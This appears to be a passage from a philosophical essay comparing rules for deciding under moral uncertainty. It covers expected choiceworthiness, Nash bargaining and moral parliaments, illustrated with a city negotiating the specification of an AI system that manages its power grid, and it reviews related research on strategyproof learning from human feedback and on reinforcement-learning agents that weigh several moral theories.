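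Deciding the two choices together uses information that deciding them separately leaves out. On utilitarianism the donation matters 19 times as much as the killing, and on common-sense morality the ratio is reversed. These ratios compare a theory's stakes in one choice with its own stakes in the other, so they require both choices but no common unit across theories.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the discrepancy as a defect. The most complete description of Jenny's situation would include every decision she will ever face, and nobody can deliberate about that. A usable theory therefore has to give approximately the right answer when she applies it to part of her life. Since no way of dividing up a life is privileged, the theory should give the same answer under many different divisions. The Nash rule fails this test, which is one of the 2019 draft's two main reasons for preferring MEC.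 The other is the Nash rule's uneven treatment of moral and ordinary risk.

MEC passes the test if every theory treats the two issues as separable, meaning that the value of one choice doesn't depend on the other. Both theories in the table do. On utilitarianism, for example, reducing extinction risk is better than supporting homeless people by 19 whether or not Jenny kills anyone. Expected choiceworthiness is a sum, so she can calculate it for each choice separately. If the theories share a unit, reducing extinction risk is better by 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 1 = 9, and letting two die is also better by 9. She arrives at the same combination whether she makes the choices separately or together.

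This defence of MEC assumes a fixed common scale. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that normalised MEC has a small-worlds problem too. If Jenny rescales the theories within each choice, each theory's favourite option scores 1 and both choices are ties. If she rescales them over all four combinations of options, the compromise wins. Broad normalisation avoids this inconsistency by setting the scales once, so she can then make her decisions one at a time.

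### A specification with two clauses

Suppose the city's specification has two unsettled clauses. Clause A determines whether a person must approve each decision to disconnect a home, and clause B whether a person must approve each decision to reroute power between lines. The residents want human approval for both, and the operator wants it for neither. Disconnections are rare but frightening. Rerouting happens hundreds of times a day, so approving each one would be expensive, and few residents would notice the difference. The residents value winning clause A at 9 and clause B at 1, while the operator values winning clause A at 1 and clause B at 9.

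If the two sides have equal weights and each side's fallback is its worst result, bargaining clause by clause settles each clause by a coin toss. Each side then expects 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. If they negotiate both clauses together, the residents win clause A, the operator wins clause B, and each side gets 9. The coin tosses would produce this result only a quarter of the time, and would be just as likely to give each side the clause it hardly cares about, worth 1.

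The package can also be better for the stronger side. With 70% of the weight, the residents have a 70% chance of winning each clause, so they expect 7 and the operator 3. The Nash rule applied to the package still gives both sides 9 as long as the residents' weight is between 10% and 90%.

These gains exist because the sides have different priorities. If both valued clause A at 9 and clause B at 1, every package would be worth a combined 10 to the two sides, and the Nash rule would give each side 5 under either procedure. Bundling shows which clause a party cares about more, but not whether it cares more than the other party does.

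The city could reach the same package without negotiation by giving each side 100 points to spread over all the clauses and awarding each clause to the higher bidder. This is the equal-range rule applied to the whole specification. Honest residents would bid 90 on clause A and 10 on clause B, and an honest operator would do the reverse. The residents couldn't win both clauses by misreporting their priorities, because they would have to bid more than 10 on A and more than 90 on B, and they have only 100 points.

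Safety clauses often aren't separable, however. Suppose that, on a shared scale, the operator would gain 4 and the residents would lose 3 if the system could disconnect homes without human approval, and that the effects would be the same if it could reroute power without approval. Each permission looks worthwhile on its own. If the system has both, a single fault could spread through the lines and cut off a district before anyone noticed, so the residents would lose 20 while the operator gained 8. A weighted sum calculated clause by clause would approve both permissions, for a total of −12. Whatever rule the city uses, it has to consider interacting clauses together.

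### Voting cycles and the decision about everything

Deciding separately also causes trouble when the parties vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop Bostrom's idea of a parliament of theories and ask how much the parliament should decide at once. In their example, three theories with equal credence rank three options as follows.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
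|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | worst | second |
| B | second | best | worst |
| C | worst | second | best |

As with narrow normalisation, choosing between two options at a time produces a cycle, since two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If three groups of a city's citizens ranked three drafts of a specification in this way, the person who set the order of the votes could choose the winner. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between C and A. If the city allowed a new vote every year, it could replace A with C, C with B, and B with A, and so return to its original specification after paying to verify three revisions.

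Separate majority votes can also produce a combination that everyone dislikes. Suppose three districts with equal weight vote on three clauses. Each clause lets the system cut off a different district without warning when power is short. That district loses 5 and the other two gain 1 each, so every clause passes by two votes to one. With all three in force, each district gains 2 and loses 5, so all of them would have been better off rejecting every clause.

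Newberry and Ord say such failures arise because a theory's number of delegates depends only on its credence. When a vote covers only a narrow question, delegates can't give way on a minor issue to get their way on an important one. But fixed numbers of delegates also stop a theory from gaining influence by claiming enormous stakes, so Newberry and Ord think avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting intransitive judgements.

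They say the problem shrinks as the parliament takes more decisions together and disappears if it settles everything in one decision. But that decision would be too complex to give anybody practical guidance. They recommend using common sense and convening the parliament when the moral stakes are significant and the options are reasonably well defined.

A single decision removes the sequence of votes, but majority preferences among the packages can still form a cycle. In the districts example, two districts would rather pass one clause at the third's expense than pass nothing, although every district would rather pass nothing than pass all three clauses. The city therefore needs a rule other than comparing packages by majority. If the fallback is to have none of the clauses, the Nash rule rejects every clause, because each one harms one district more than it benefits the others.

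Thirty yes-or-no clauses give more than a billion possible packages, but finding the efficient ones can still be manageable. If there are only two parties, and the value each places on a clause doesn't depend on how the others are settled, the city can rank the clauses by how much more they matter to the residents than to the operator, relative to each side's other priorities. Every efficient package then gives the residents the clauses above some point in the ranking and the operator those below it, with at most one clause decided by lottery. Settling everything together is intractable because clauses interact, there are usually more than two parties, and nobody knows which questions will arise later.

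### How much can one decide now?

Plant defends bargaining against the problem of small worlds, as do Kaczmarek and colleagues. Plant gives the example of a student who, like Lloyd's Kathleen, has to choose both a career and where to donate. If she settles the two separately, she naively splits both her career and her donations. But half a career in each field is unlikely to achieve much, so she might do better to settle them together and specialise. Plant replies to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt that planning a life is also complicated for someone who is certain about morality, and that this complexity is no reason to follow simplistic rules.

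That is true, but it only partly answers the objection. Someone certain about morality can usually treat unrelated choices separately without much loss, whereas Jenny's two separate coin flips might give her a combination that scores −9 on both of her theories.

Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more precise reply, decisionism, which says that an agent's options in a situation are the plans she can decide on there and then. No one can decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, except perhaps someone about to die, but almost anyone can decide on one of Jenny's four combinations. On this view, the only permissible plan in their marketplace, where theories bargain over resources or chances to decide, is to let two die and reduce extinction risk. If Jenny took the choices separately, all four combinations could be permissible.

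This reply depends on what Jenny knows when she decides. If she hears about the $1 million only after deciding whether to kill, the killing is the only choice she can plan for, and the marketplace either permits it or settles it by a coin toss. If she had heard about the money an hour earlier, the marketplace would have forbidden the killing, even though the money has nothing to do with the person who would die. MEC with a common unit forbids the killing in both cases. The theories could bargain over choices that Jenny might face later, but she would then have to estimate how likely each one was, and the decision would again expand towards a single decision about everything.

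Decisionism also needs a rule about keeping to plans. If Jenny lets two people die on Monday and plans to donate to reducing extinction risk on Tuesday, only the donation is left to decide on Tuesday. If she decided afresh, the two theories would be evenly opposed and either charity would be permissible. She would then have followed the common-sense theory on Monday with no guarantee of following the other theory on Tuesday. She therefore has to keep to Monday's plan for as long as her credences stay the same.

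The scope of the decision matters even in the case that motivated the marketplace, where a donor is torn between deworming and soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that, according to both theories, her donation is high-stakes compared with any other decision she expects to face. Without this assumption, one theory might give up its share of the money in return for control of a later choice, and the donor would no longer split her money in proportion to her credences.

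A city can't rely on decisionism to fix the scope of its negotiations, because what a council can decide now depends on its staff, timetable and rules, all of which it can change. Software can also compare far more packages than a person can, so a city that used it would have to bundle more clauses than one that worked by hand. Decisionism does set a sensible minimum, which is that the city should consider together any clauses already under negotiation.

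### Trading across clauses

For Jenny, the difference between deciding separately and together is troubling because only her description of the decision has changed, while the facts about her theories are the same. But whether a city and a company negotiate two clauses together is a fact about their negotiation. The results differ because talks confined to one clause prevent an exchange that both sides want. People routinely give way on one issue in return for another, and a rule that ignored this would miss the gain from 5 to 9. The small-worlds objection therefore has much less force against bargaining among people than against bargaining among theories.

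Among people, the more serious problem is that whoever groups the clauses has power over the result. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) models a proposer who can divide policies into parts and combine the parts into bills, which a legislature then votes on one by one. In an extreme example from The Wall Street Journal's *Why Trump's 'One Big Beautiful Bill' Is Bad for Democracy* (2025), a committee agrees on proposals in 10 of 11 policy areas but votes them all down when someone bundles them into three bills in a particular way.

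In a five-member council, two members might like all three clauses of a specification while each of the others likes only one, a different one in each case. Each clause would then pass three to two in a separate vote. But if the council votes on the clauses as a package and members care equally about each clause, the three who dislike two of them reject it. Conversely, if two members dislike every clause and each of the others likes a different two, every clause fails separately but the package passes.

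Bargaining over packages doesn't remove this power. Suppose only one clause is open, worth 10 to each side, so the Nash rule settles it by a coin toss and the operator expects 5. The operator then proposes a second clause, which would let it sell records of when each household uses electricity. The sale is worth almost nothing to the operator, but preventing it is worth 10 to the residents. With gains measured from each side's worst result, the Nash rule now gives the residents their privacy and the operator the original clause for certain. The operator has doubled its expected gain by giving up something it barely valued, much as it could gain by adding Blackout to a list of specifications.

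The city can prevent this by measuring each side's gains relative to what it already has. If the operator has no right to sell the records without an agreement, the residents' fallback includes their privacy, and the original clause is again decided by a coin toss. If the city instead uses hypothetical worst results as the fallback, perhaps to avoid rewarding existing power, it loses this protection. It could still refuse to consider a clause unless the proposer showed what it would gain from winning it.

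Exchanges can also hurt some members of a party. The residents' negotiators might give up clause A in return for lower bills, which would benefit most residents but remove the protection of the few who depend on ventilators. The guarantee for those households therefore has to stay outside any package. Another difficulty is that a verifier can't fully check an exchange that reaches beyond the specification. If the operator offers to build a sports centre in return for looser limits on disconnections, a verifier can check that the system keeps within the looser limits, but not that the sports centre gets built. An exchange between two clauses of the same specification is safer, because the certificate covers both.

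### New clauses and reopened deals

A package deal is vulnerable once one side has what it wanted. Suppose the city settles clause A in January and clause B in June, and the operator concedes A on the understanding that it will win B. If the June council considers B on its own, the Nash rule prescribes a coin toss, so the operator expects 4.5 in total and the residents expect 9.5. An operator that foresaw this would refuse to concede A in January, which would leave two coin tosses and an expected 5 for each side. The two clauses therefore have to take effect together, or the agreement has to provide that reopening one reopens the other.

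Requirements that appear after the deal are harder to fit in. If the grid's software gains a new ability, such as controlling car chargers, the city needs a clause about it. Deciding that clause alone rules out trading it for something else, while reopening the whole specification puts settled clauses at risk. Under the points scheme, a side that had used all its points would have none for the new clause. The city could hold back some points for later clauses, but it would have to guess how many.

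Experience can also change what the parties want. Suppose that a year of operation shows that rerouting causes most power cuts and that wrongful disconnections hardly ever happen. The residents now value clause A at 2 and clause B at 8, while the operator's values are still 1 and 9. If the parties bargain again from their worst results, the Nash rule lets the residents keep clause A and gives them a 3/8 chance of winning clause B as well. The residents' expected value rises from 2 under the old deal to 5, and the operator's falls from 9 to about 5.6.

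The operator could reasonably object that it bought equipment relying on the deal. By contrast, if Jenny becomes convinced of utilitarianism after Monday, she should act on her new credences, and she owes nothing to the theory she has given up. Newberry and Ord list when a moral parliament should repeal its policies as an open question. A city deciding whether to repeal a policy has to consider what people did in reliance on it, which might mean compensating the operator or giving it time to adapt.

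Never reopening the deal would be worse, because an AI system can change faster than the people who agreed to its specification. A new version of the system will need a new certificate anyway, so the city could reopen all the clauses together then. But the company usually decides when to release a new version, so it could time the release for when its bargaining position was strong. A fixed date for renegotiation, perhaps every two years, would limit this advantage, as long as the city chose the date before either side could tell whom a change would favour.

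## Delegates who negotiate and vote: the moral parliament

Trading one clause for another requires parties who can make deals and a rule for deciding once negotiation ends. In the moral parliament, delegates for each moral theory negotiate and then vote. Bostrom illustrated it with someone who has 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in moral egoism, the view that she should pursue only her own interests. The egoist delegates control most decisions, but the utilitarian delegates can give up their influence on everything else to win what they care about most. She might therefore donate part of her income to research on risks of human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

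Bostrom's sketch left the rules of negotiation and voting open. Greaves replaced the assembly with the Nash bargaining formula, using a credence-weighted draw as the fallback, while Newberry and Ord kept the assembly and wrote rules for it.

### How the parliament decides

Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so in a parliament of 100, Alice's demanding theory has 30 and her lenient theory has 70. The delegates may then negotiate by trading votes on different motions, proposing new options, or agreeing to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this rule proportional chances voting.

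Proportional chances voting gives large parties a reason to bargain. A party with 51 of 100 delegates can ignore the other 49 under majority rule, but under proportional chances voting it faces a 49% chance of a bad result if they all vote against it, so it gains by offering them something to win their votes.

The last step is a trick that Bostrom had also used. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates negotiate and vote believing a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. They want to keep the incentive to compromise without the risk that an option almost all delegates reject wins by luck.

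In the power grid case, 50 delegates represent the residents and 50 the operator. Without a deal, Strict and Free get 50 votes each, which is worth 5 to each side. Bounded is worth 8 to each, so all 100 delegates vote for it, and it wins under either version of the last step.

The trick matters when the sides are unequal. Suppose the residents have 90 delegates and the operator 10. Without a deal, the residents expect 9 and the operator 1. The residents would refuse to give Bounded all the votes, because it is worth only 8 to them. But both sides gain if 70 delegates vote for Strict and 30 for Bounded, since the residents then expect 9.4 and the operator 2.4. The operator's delegates give up their votes for Free to get this deal, but the plurality rule then selects Strict and the operator gets nothing.

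If the delegates represent moral theories, nobody loses out, although it is odd that a negotiated concession has no effect on what the person does. But an actual operator represented this way would have given up a real chance in exchange for a promise that was never going to be kept.

A parliament voting on a single motion ignores stakes, as "my favourite theory" does, because the delegates have nothing to trade. Alice's parliament, for example, sends her to dinner by 70 votes to 30. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suggested adding dummy bills so that the delegates of the theory with more at stake have something to offer. This would mean deceiving the delegates again, since they would have to believe the bills are real.

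### What Kira should eat

Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the lentils least. She divides her credence among four moral views. Human Welfare counts only people, Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but not clams, Animal Welfare counts people, pigs and clams, and No Pork forbids eating pork. The table shows which dishes each view permits.

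| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | yes | no | no | no |
| Linguine with clams | no | yes | no | yes |
| Lentil curry | no | no | yes | yes |

"My favourite theory" picks the pie. "My favourite option", which picks the dish most likely to be permissible, leads to the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. MEC probably picks the lentils, because more is at stake if killing animals is wrong than if only Kira's enjoyment matters.

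Newberry and Ord think the parliament would also settle on lentils, though they say the example is too loosely specified for a formal verdict. The delegates of three views would work against the pie, those of Animal Welfare against the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to lentils.

The argument has a gap, though. Lentils are the worst dish according to Human Welfare, so its delegates would rather keep a 40% chance of the pie than agree to lentils for certain. Vertebrate Welfare slightly prefers the linguine to the lentils, and Animal Welfare's ten delegates have nothing to offer in return for Vertebrate Welfare's votes. If the bargaining covers only this dinner, a deal on linguine is easier to reach. Suppose Human Welfare values the pie at 10, the linguine at 9 and the lentils at 0, and No Pork's delegates would otherwise split their votes evenly between the two dishes they permit. Without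 a deal, Human Welfare expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.6. If everyone except Animal Welfare votes for linguine, it expects 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork gain too, because the deal rules out the pie.

Animal Welfare could do better if the parliament were also voting on something else, such as where Kira donates. It could then offer its ten votes on that motion in return for Vertebrate Welfare's 30 votes for lentils. With Animal Welfare's own ten votes and No Pork's 20, lentils would beat the pie 60 to 40. Newberry and Ord's verdict therefore requires more than one motion, although they present the case as a single decision.

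### Compromises that a weighted sum can't select

Newberry and Ord's positive case for the parliament rests on a diagram whose axes show how choiceworthy an option is on each of two theories. Option A is excellent on one theory and barely acceptable on the other, while option B is the reverse. Between them is a shaded region of options that are at least fairly good on both theories.

For any weights and any exchange rate between the theories, options with the same expected choiceworthiness under MEC lie on a straight line, and these lines are parallel. The best option is the first one that such a line touches as it slides inwards from the top right. If a compromise lies below the straight line from A to B, the sliding line touches A or B first, whatever its slope. If the compromise lies above the line from A to B, lines with some slopes touch it first, but the range of those slopes may be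 narrow.

The power grid case has an example of each kind. Cautious, the specification under which the system does very little, is worth 4 to each side. It lies below the line from Strict to Free, which passes through (5, 5), so no weighted sum selects it. A weaker version of Bounded, worth 6 to each side, lies above the line. If the residents and the operator have equal weights, the sum selects this version only if one unit of the residents' utility is worth between 2/3 and 3/2 units of the operator's. Outside this range, the sum selects Strict or Free.

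The parliament selects the weaker Bounded whatever the exchange rate is, because each side values it at 6 on its own scale and the draw at 5. This is an advantage when two theories have no common unit. But Newberry and Ord also want to allow compromises below the line from Strict to Free, and their procedure fails to do this if delegates value lotteries at their expected value. The draw that the delegates fear lies on that line, so any option below the line is worse than the draw for at least one side, which would refuse it. With equal numbers of delegates, both sides turn down Cautious, because they value it at 4 and the draw at 5.

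Only delegates who dislike gambling would choose Cautious. A moral theory may not imply any attitude toward gambles over its own success. But it is quite ordinary for residents to dislike gambling with their electricity supply, so such a compromise is more plausible for a city than for Alice.

### Delegates who know the rules

Newberry and Ord accept that delegates in a real parliament would realize they were being misled, at least over time. If the residents have 51 delegates and know that the plurality winner takes everything, they vote for Strict and have no reason to discuss Bounded. The incentive to compromise depends entirely on delegates' false belief about the voting rule, and a public body that must publish its procedures can't keep up that belief.

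The city could hold the lottery openly instead. It would rarely have to draw lots when a compromise as good as Bounded is available, because both sides would put all their votes on it. But this requires the delegates to keep their promises. If the operator's 50 delegates vote for Bounded as agreed and the residents' 50 switch to Strict, the residents expect 9 and the operator 4. The operator has the same incentive to switch to Free. If both sides switch, each expects 5. Either side does better by breaking the deal whatever the other does, so a secret ballot would probably destroy the agreement. The philosopher can assume that imagined delegates keep their word, but the city would need public votes or a contract that takes effect only when both sides have voted as promised.

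A real lottery also gives power to anyone willing to vote for something terrible. Suppose Blackout is on the list and the delegates have agreed on Bounded. If one delegate in a hundred votes for Blackout instead, the residents' expected loss is 0.98, more than if twelve delegates moved from Bounded to Free. The residents would concede a lot to change that one delegate's vote. In a comment quoted in the LessWrong thread, Bostrom stipulated that the imaginary delegates don't engage in blackmail, but admitted that he had no full definition of blackmail. He also hadn't defined who sets the agenda. A city could try to outlaw threats, but it would have to distinguish them from sincere preferences.

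### Delegates who lie

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule picks a single winner from voters' rankings, and any of three or more options can win, then either one voter always gets her favourite or in some situations a voter does better by misstating her ranking.

The theorem doesn't apply to drawing one ballot at random, because the winner depends on chance as well as the rankings. Nobody gains by naming anything but her true favourite, but if everyone does name her favourite, the compromise, Bounded, gets no votes. Negotiation makes Bounded possible again, though it also gives each side a reason to misrepresent how much it likes Bounded.

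Under the Nash rule, the residents and the operator could each gain by reporting Bounded as worth 4 instead of 8, because the rule compensates a side that appears to gain little. The table gives the true values for the residents and the operator, in that order, for each pair of reports about Bounded, with the fallback at (0, 0).

| | Residents report 8 | Residents report 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator reports 8 | 8, 8 | 8.33, 6.67 |
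| Operator reports 4 | 6.67, 8.33 | 5, 5 |

An operator that expects the residents to be honest gains a third of a unit by lying. If it expects them to lie, it does better by being honest, getting 6.67 instead of 5. Each side would like to be the only liar, but risks a coin toss between Strict and Free if the other lies too.

A larger lie gains the operator more, up to a point. If the residents are honest and the operator reports 2.5, the operator gets 8.67 and the residents 5.33. If it reports 1.5, Bounded looks worse than a coin toss, the rule selects the toss, and the operator gets 5. A liar therefore needs a good estimate of the other side's numbers. Replacing the fallback with the draw, as Greaves does for the parliament, increases the gain from the original lie. A report of 4 then gives a 73% chance of Bounded and a 27% chance of Free, worth 8.54 to the operator and 5.83 to the residents.

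None of this affects Alice, because her theories don't submit reports. Newberry and Ord say they can set the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem aside by stipulation, just as they stipulate that the delegates don't know the final rule.

Developers who train models on human feedback can't stipulate that labellers are honest. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who compare a model's outputs and want the finished model to serve their own preferences. They prove that labellers can gain by misreporting under two published methods for learning from people who disagree. Under one of these methods, a single dishonest labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their construction, she overstates how much she cares about a feature of the outputs that actually matters to nobody.

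They also prove a limit on strategyproof methods, under which no labeller can ever gain by misreporting. With k labellers, any such method yields, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the total welfare that the best policy would give. The proof converts the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeller, who may disagree with all the rest, or choose between two fixed outputs, which may be worthless to everyone.

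Their own method avoids this loss by tolerating a small incentive to lie. It estimates each labeller's preferences as a list of weights on features, takes the median weight for each feature, and then chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. A labeller whose weight is above the median can't move it by exaggerating further. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each labeller answers more questions, provided the questions cover the possible behaviours well. The guarantee also assumes that the policy can vary each feature independently. Clauses that interact, like the two permissions that together could black out a district, violate that assumption. Like any median, the method ignores how strongly people care, so a labeller on a ventilator counts no more than a neighbour with a mild preference on the same side of the median.

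*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a more hopeful result about ordinary training from human feedback. If labellers give the same answer every time they see the same comparison, they can misreport which output they prefer but not how strongly. In that limit the training converges to voting by issues, which is strategyproof. However, voting on each clause separately rules out trades between clauses.

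### Learning agents that follow several theories

Programmers can build a moral parliament in software. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained small software agents to act on several moral theories at once. A reinforcement learning agent normally learns by trial and error to maximize a single numerical reward. Ecoffet and Lehman instead gave each agent one choiceworthiness function per theory and fixed the credences in advance. The agents moved around a small grid on which a runaway trolley headed for one to ten people.

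In their first scheme, Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes for an entire episode. At every step it can spend votes for or against each possible action. The votes are weighted by the theory's credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Each theory is a separate learner that tries to get the most choiceworthiness from its budget. The scheme is named after Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and does not involve multiplying gains. A city could similarly give each side points to spread over the clauses of a specification.

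Nash voting failed on the simplest task, in which the agent could pull a switch to divert a trolley from X people to one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology, here a theory that judges acts by rules, counts only the people whom the agent harms by acting. As X grows, we would expect a smaller credence in utilitarianism to be enough for pulling the switch. Instead, the theory with the higher credence determined the choice whatever X was, because each theory's delegate used all its votes on its preferred option. When an episode contained two trolleys and the delegates didn't know how many people the second one would threaten, they saved votes for it if the stakes of the first were low, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to stakes.

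A harder task offered a compromise. The values were as follows.

| | Push a large man | Divert onto 2 people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting always chose to push or to do nothing, except for minor artefacts. The theory with slightly more credence could always outvote the other, so it had no reason to accept the middle option of diverting the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman then trained each theory against opponents with varying preferences, without revealing which opponent it faced, and the agent sometimes diverted the trolley. Secrecy encouraged compromise here, as it does in Newberry and Ord's parliament.

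Their other scheme, variance voting, computes each theory's votes from its actual values instead of letting the theory choose them. It divides those values by a measure of their typical spread over the situations the agent meets, then weights them by credence. This is the equal-variance rule with a broad scale. If we treat the task as a single decision with six people on the track and equal credences, diverting the trolley scores about 0.43, doing nothing −0.20 and pushing −0.22. Consistent with this, variance voting found the compromise when the credences were close.

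It failed as Blackout would lead us to expect. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that utilitarianism rates at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory ever favors this action, but adding it led the agent to do nothing in many cases where it had previously pulled the switch. In a single decision with five people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to pull the switch rises from 50% to about 89%. Deleting the action would help here, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favors doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would force it back into the set of options. Adding the action did not affect Nash voting.

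They also considered letting a random draw pick the theory that decides, which is proportional chances voting without negotiation. A draw never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite, and it is dangerous when repeated. If a theory with 0.1% credence wants to shut down the internet forever and the agent draws at every step, the chance that the agent has shut it down passes one half after about 700 steps. Drawing once before deployment doesn't remove the problem, because many teams may deploy agents that each make their own draw, and every update of the credences calls for a new one. If a city used a real lottery, each revision of the specification would give whoever wants the worst option another chance to win. Newberry and Ord's hidden plurality rule would prevent such wins among theories.

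If a theory's credence sets its voting budget, and casting votes costs the square of their number, deontology at 40% credence can cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and loses to utilitarianism at 60%, which can cast √0.6 ≈ 0.77. But if deontology is split into two variants of 20% each that agree about the case, together they cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and scaling its votes by credence afterwards. If a city gave each registered group its own budget under the same quadratic cost, the operator would have a reason to register more companies.

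The other result concerns sequences of votes. In one task, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. With a standard training method, the agent often lied and then didn't push, which is worse on both theories than either doing nothing or finishing the job. Utilitarianism had voted strongly for the lie because its estimates were based on controlling the next step too, but deontology outvoted it there. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by having each theory estimate an action's value from what the agent would actually do afterwards. This fix isn't available to council members, who can make the same mistake when they back an unpopular first clause because they expect to win the vote on the second.

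The experiments are small, with a single training run for each variant. Many of the Nash voting runs never settled, so Ecoffet and Lehman chose the picture they judged best represented the equilibrium. Variance voting was steadier, but they construct a case in which it can't settle. Choosing one action changes which situations the agent meets, which changes the spread of each theory's values, which makes the other action win, and the cycle repeats. They didn't argue for either scheme, and they expected impossibility theorems to leave a range of reasonable schemes, each with a different defect.

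*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats moral uncertainty formally as a problem of adding up social welfare and proposes methods that no low-credence theory can dominate. It argues partly that a society is unlikely to accept machines that may ignore the views it has most credence in. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), however, designers of artificial moral agents still typically build in one ethical theory as the truth. The paper also objects that any numerical penalty for a forbidden act already determines how moral conflicts are resolved. This objection applies to Ecoffet and Lehman's agents, because a deontology that rates a push at −4 and a diversion at −1 would choose one push over five diversions.

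Language models can act as delegates that argue with each other. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) sets up panels of model-generated characters with different ethical outlooks to debate which patients should get scarce ventilators, more to produce an auditable record of the arguments than to reach a verdict. Such panels call for caution, because *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that identical models made more utilitarian judgements when they discussed moral dilemmas together than when they answered alone. Groups of people show a similar shift, but mostly for different reasons. In a parliament of language models, discussion could therefore alter the decision even if no delegate made a deal and no credence changed.

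### A parliament anyone can run

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built the *Moral Parliament Tool* to help donors who are unsure about ethics divide their money. The user fills a parliament with delegates of different worldviews, picks some projects, and chooses a rule for dividing the money among the projects. The tool uses no learning agents.

In this tool, a worldview is a set of scores between 0 and 1. They represent the weight it gives to different kinds of creature, to present and future individuals, to creating good as opposed to preventing harm, and to pleasure, flourishing or justice, as well as its attitude to risk. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives humans full weight and animals none, values justice but not pleasure, and avoids risk. Each of the 19 invented projects has a matching profile of whom and what it benefits, and a scale, the size of its effect if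 it succeeds. The tool combines these with the worldviews' scores to calculate how strongly each worldview supports each project.

Rethink Priorities tried the rules on a parliament meant to resemble the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, so two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates chose among nine projects on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes.

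"My favourite theory" put the money into preventing catastrophes. MEC divided it between shrimp welfare and AI risk, which have enormous stakes on some worldviews. Ranked choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers them to those voters' next choices, selected shrimp welfare. Approval voting, Nash bargaining and a marketplace in which each worldview spends its own share spread the money widely.

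Some of this disagreement comes from how the tool sets up each rule. Delegates using approval voting choose among ways of dividing the whole budget, while those using ranked choice voting choose among single projects, so ranked choice voting couldn't have recommended splitting the budget. Nash bargaining stays close to the marketplace because it starts from the marketplace's division of the money, the default that made bargains rare. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the rules, gives the rule of thumb that a compromise project must be at least half as good as each side's favourite. Bounded passes easily, at 8 out of 10.

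The results also depend on guesses about facts. One invented project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. At its default scale, it did poorly under every rule Rethink Priorities tested in a parliament that represented all the worldviews equally. When they multiplied its scale by ten, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't. Rethink Priorities had chosen the default scales partly because they produced intuitive rankings, so the tool is better evidence about how the rules differ than about where to give money.

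The rules are easier to compare on the power grid, where each is applied to the same three specifications. The tool's approval voters approve any option that gives them at least 80% of their best result. The Borda rule scores each option by its place in the rankings. Delegates vote honestly and negotiate only in the last two rows.

| Rule | 50 residents, 50 operator | 51 residents, 49 operator |
|---|---|---|
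| Most first places | Strict and Free tie | Strict |
| Ranked choice | Strict and Free tie | Strict |
| Borda | all three tie | Strict |
| Approval at 80% | Bounded | Bounded |
| Weighted sum on a shared scale | Bounded | Bounded |
| Nash rule from (0, 0) | Bounded | Bounded |
| Newberry and Ord's parliament | Bounded | Bounded |

Ranked choice voting eliminates Bounded first, because it is everyone's second choice and nobody's first. Approval voting selects Bounded, but narrowly. If Bounded were worth 7.9 to the operator, the operator's delegates would not approve it, and with 51 residents Strict and Bounded would tie.

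Rethink Priorities concludes that we are about as uncertain about the right rule as about the right moral theory. Alice can only try to resolve her uncertainty about the rule through more philosophy. A city's laws, however, determine who may adopt a procedure, and its council can adopt one even if its members disagree about which is best.

The tool's delegates need not represent moral theories. Rethink Priorities says that their number may instead reflect how much weight different stakeholders should get, and it has built what it calls proof-of-concept parliaments for narrower questions, such as which animals a donor should help. If a city used the tool to represent its residents, whoever configured it would enter the residents' preferences for them as a row of scores. Unlike a moral theory, the residents could object that their scores are wrong, but the tool has no step for consulting them.
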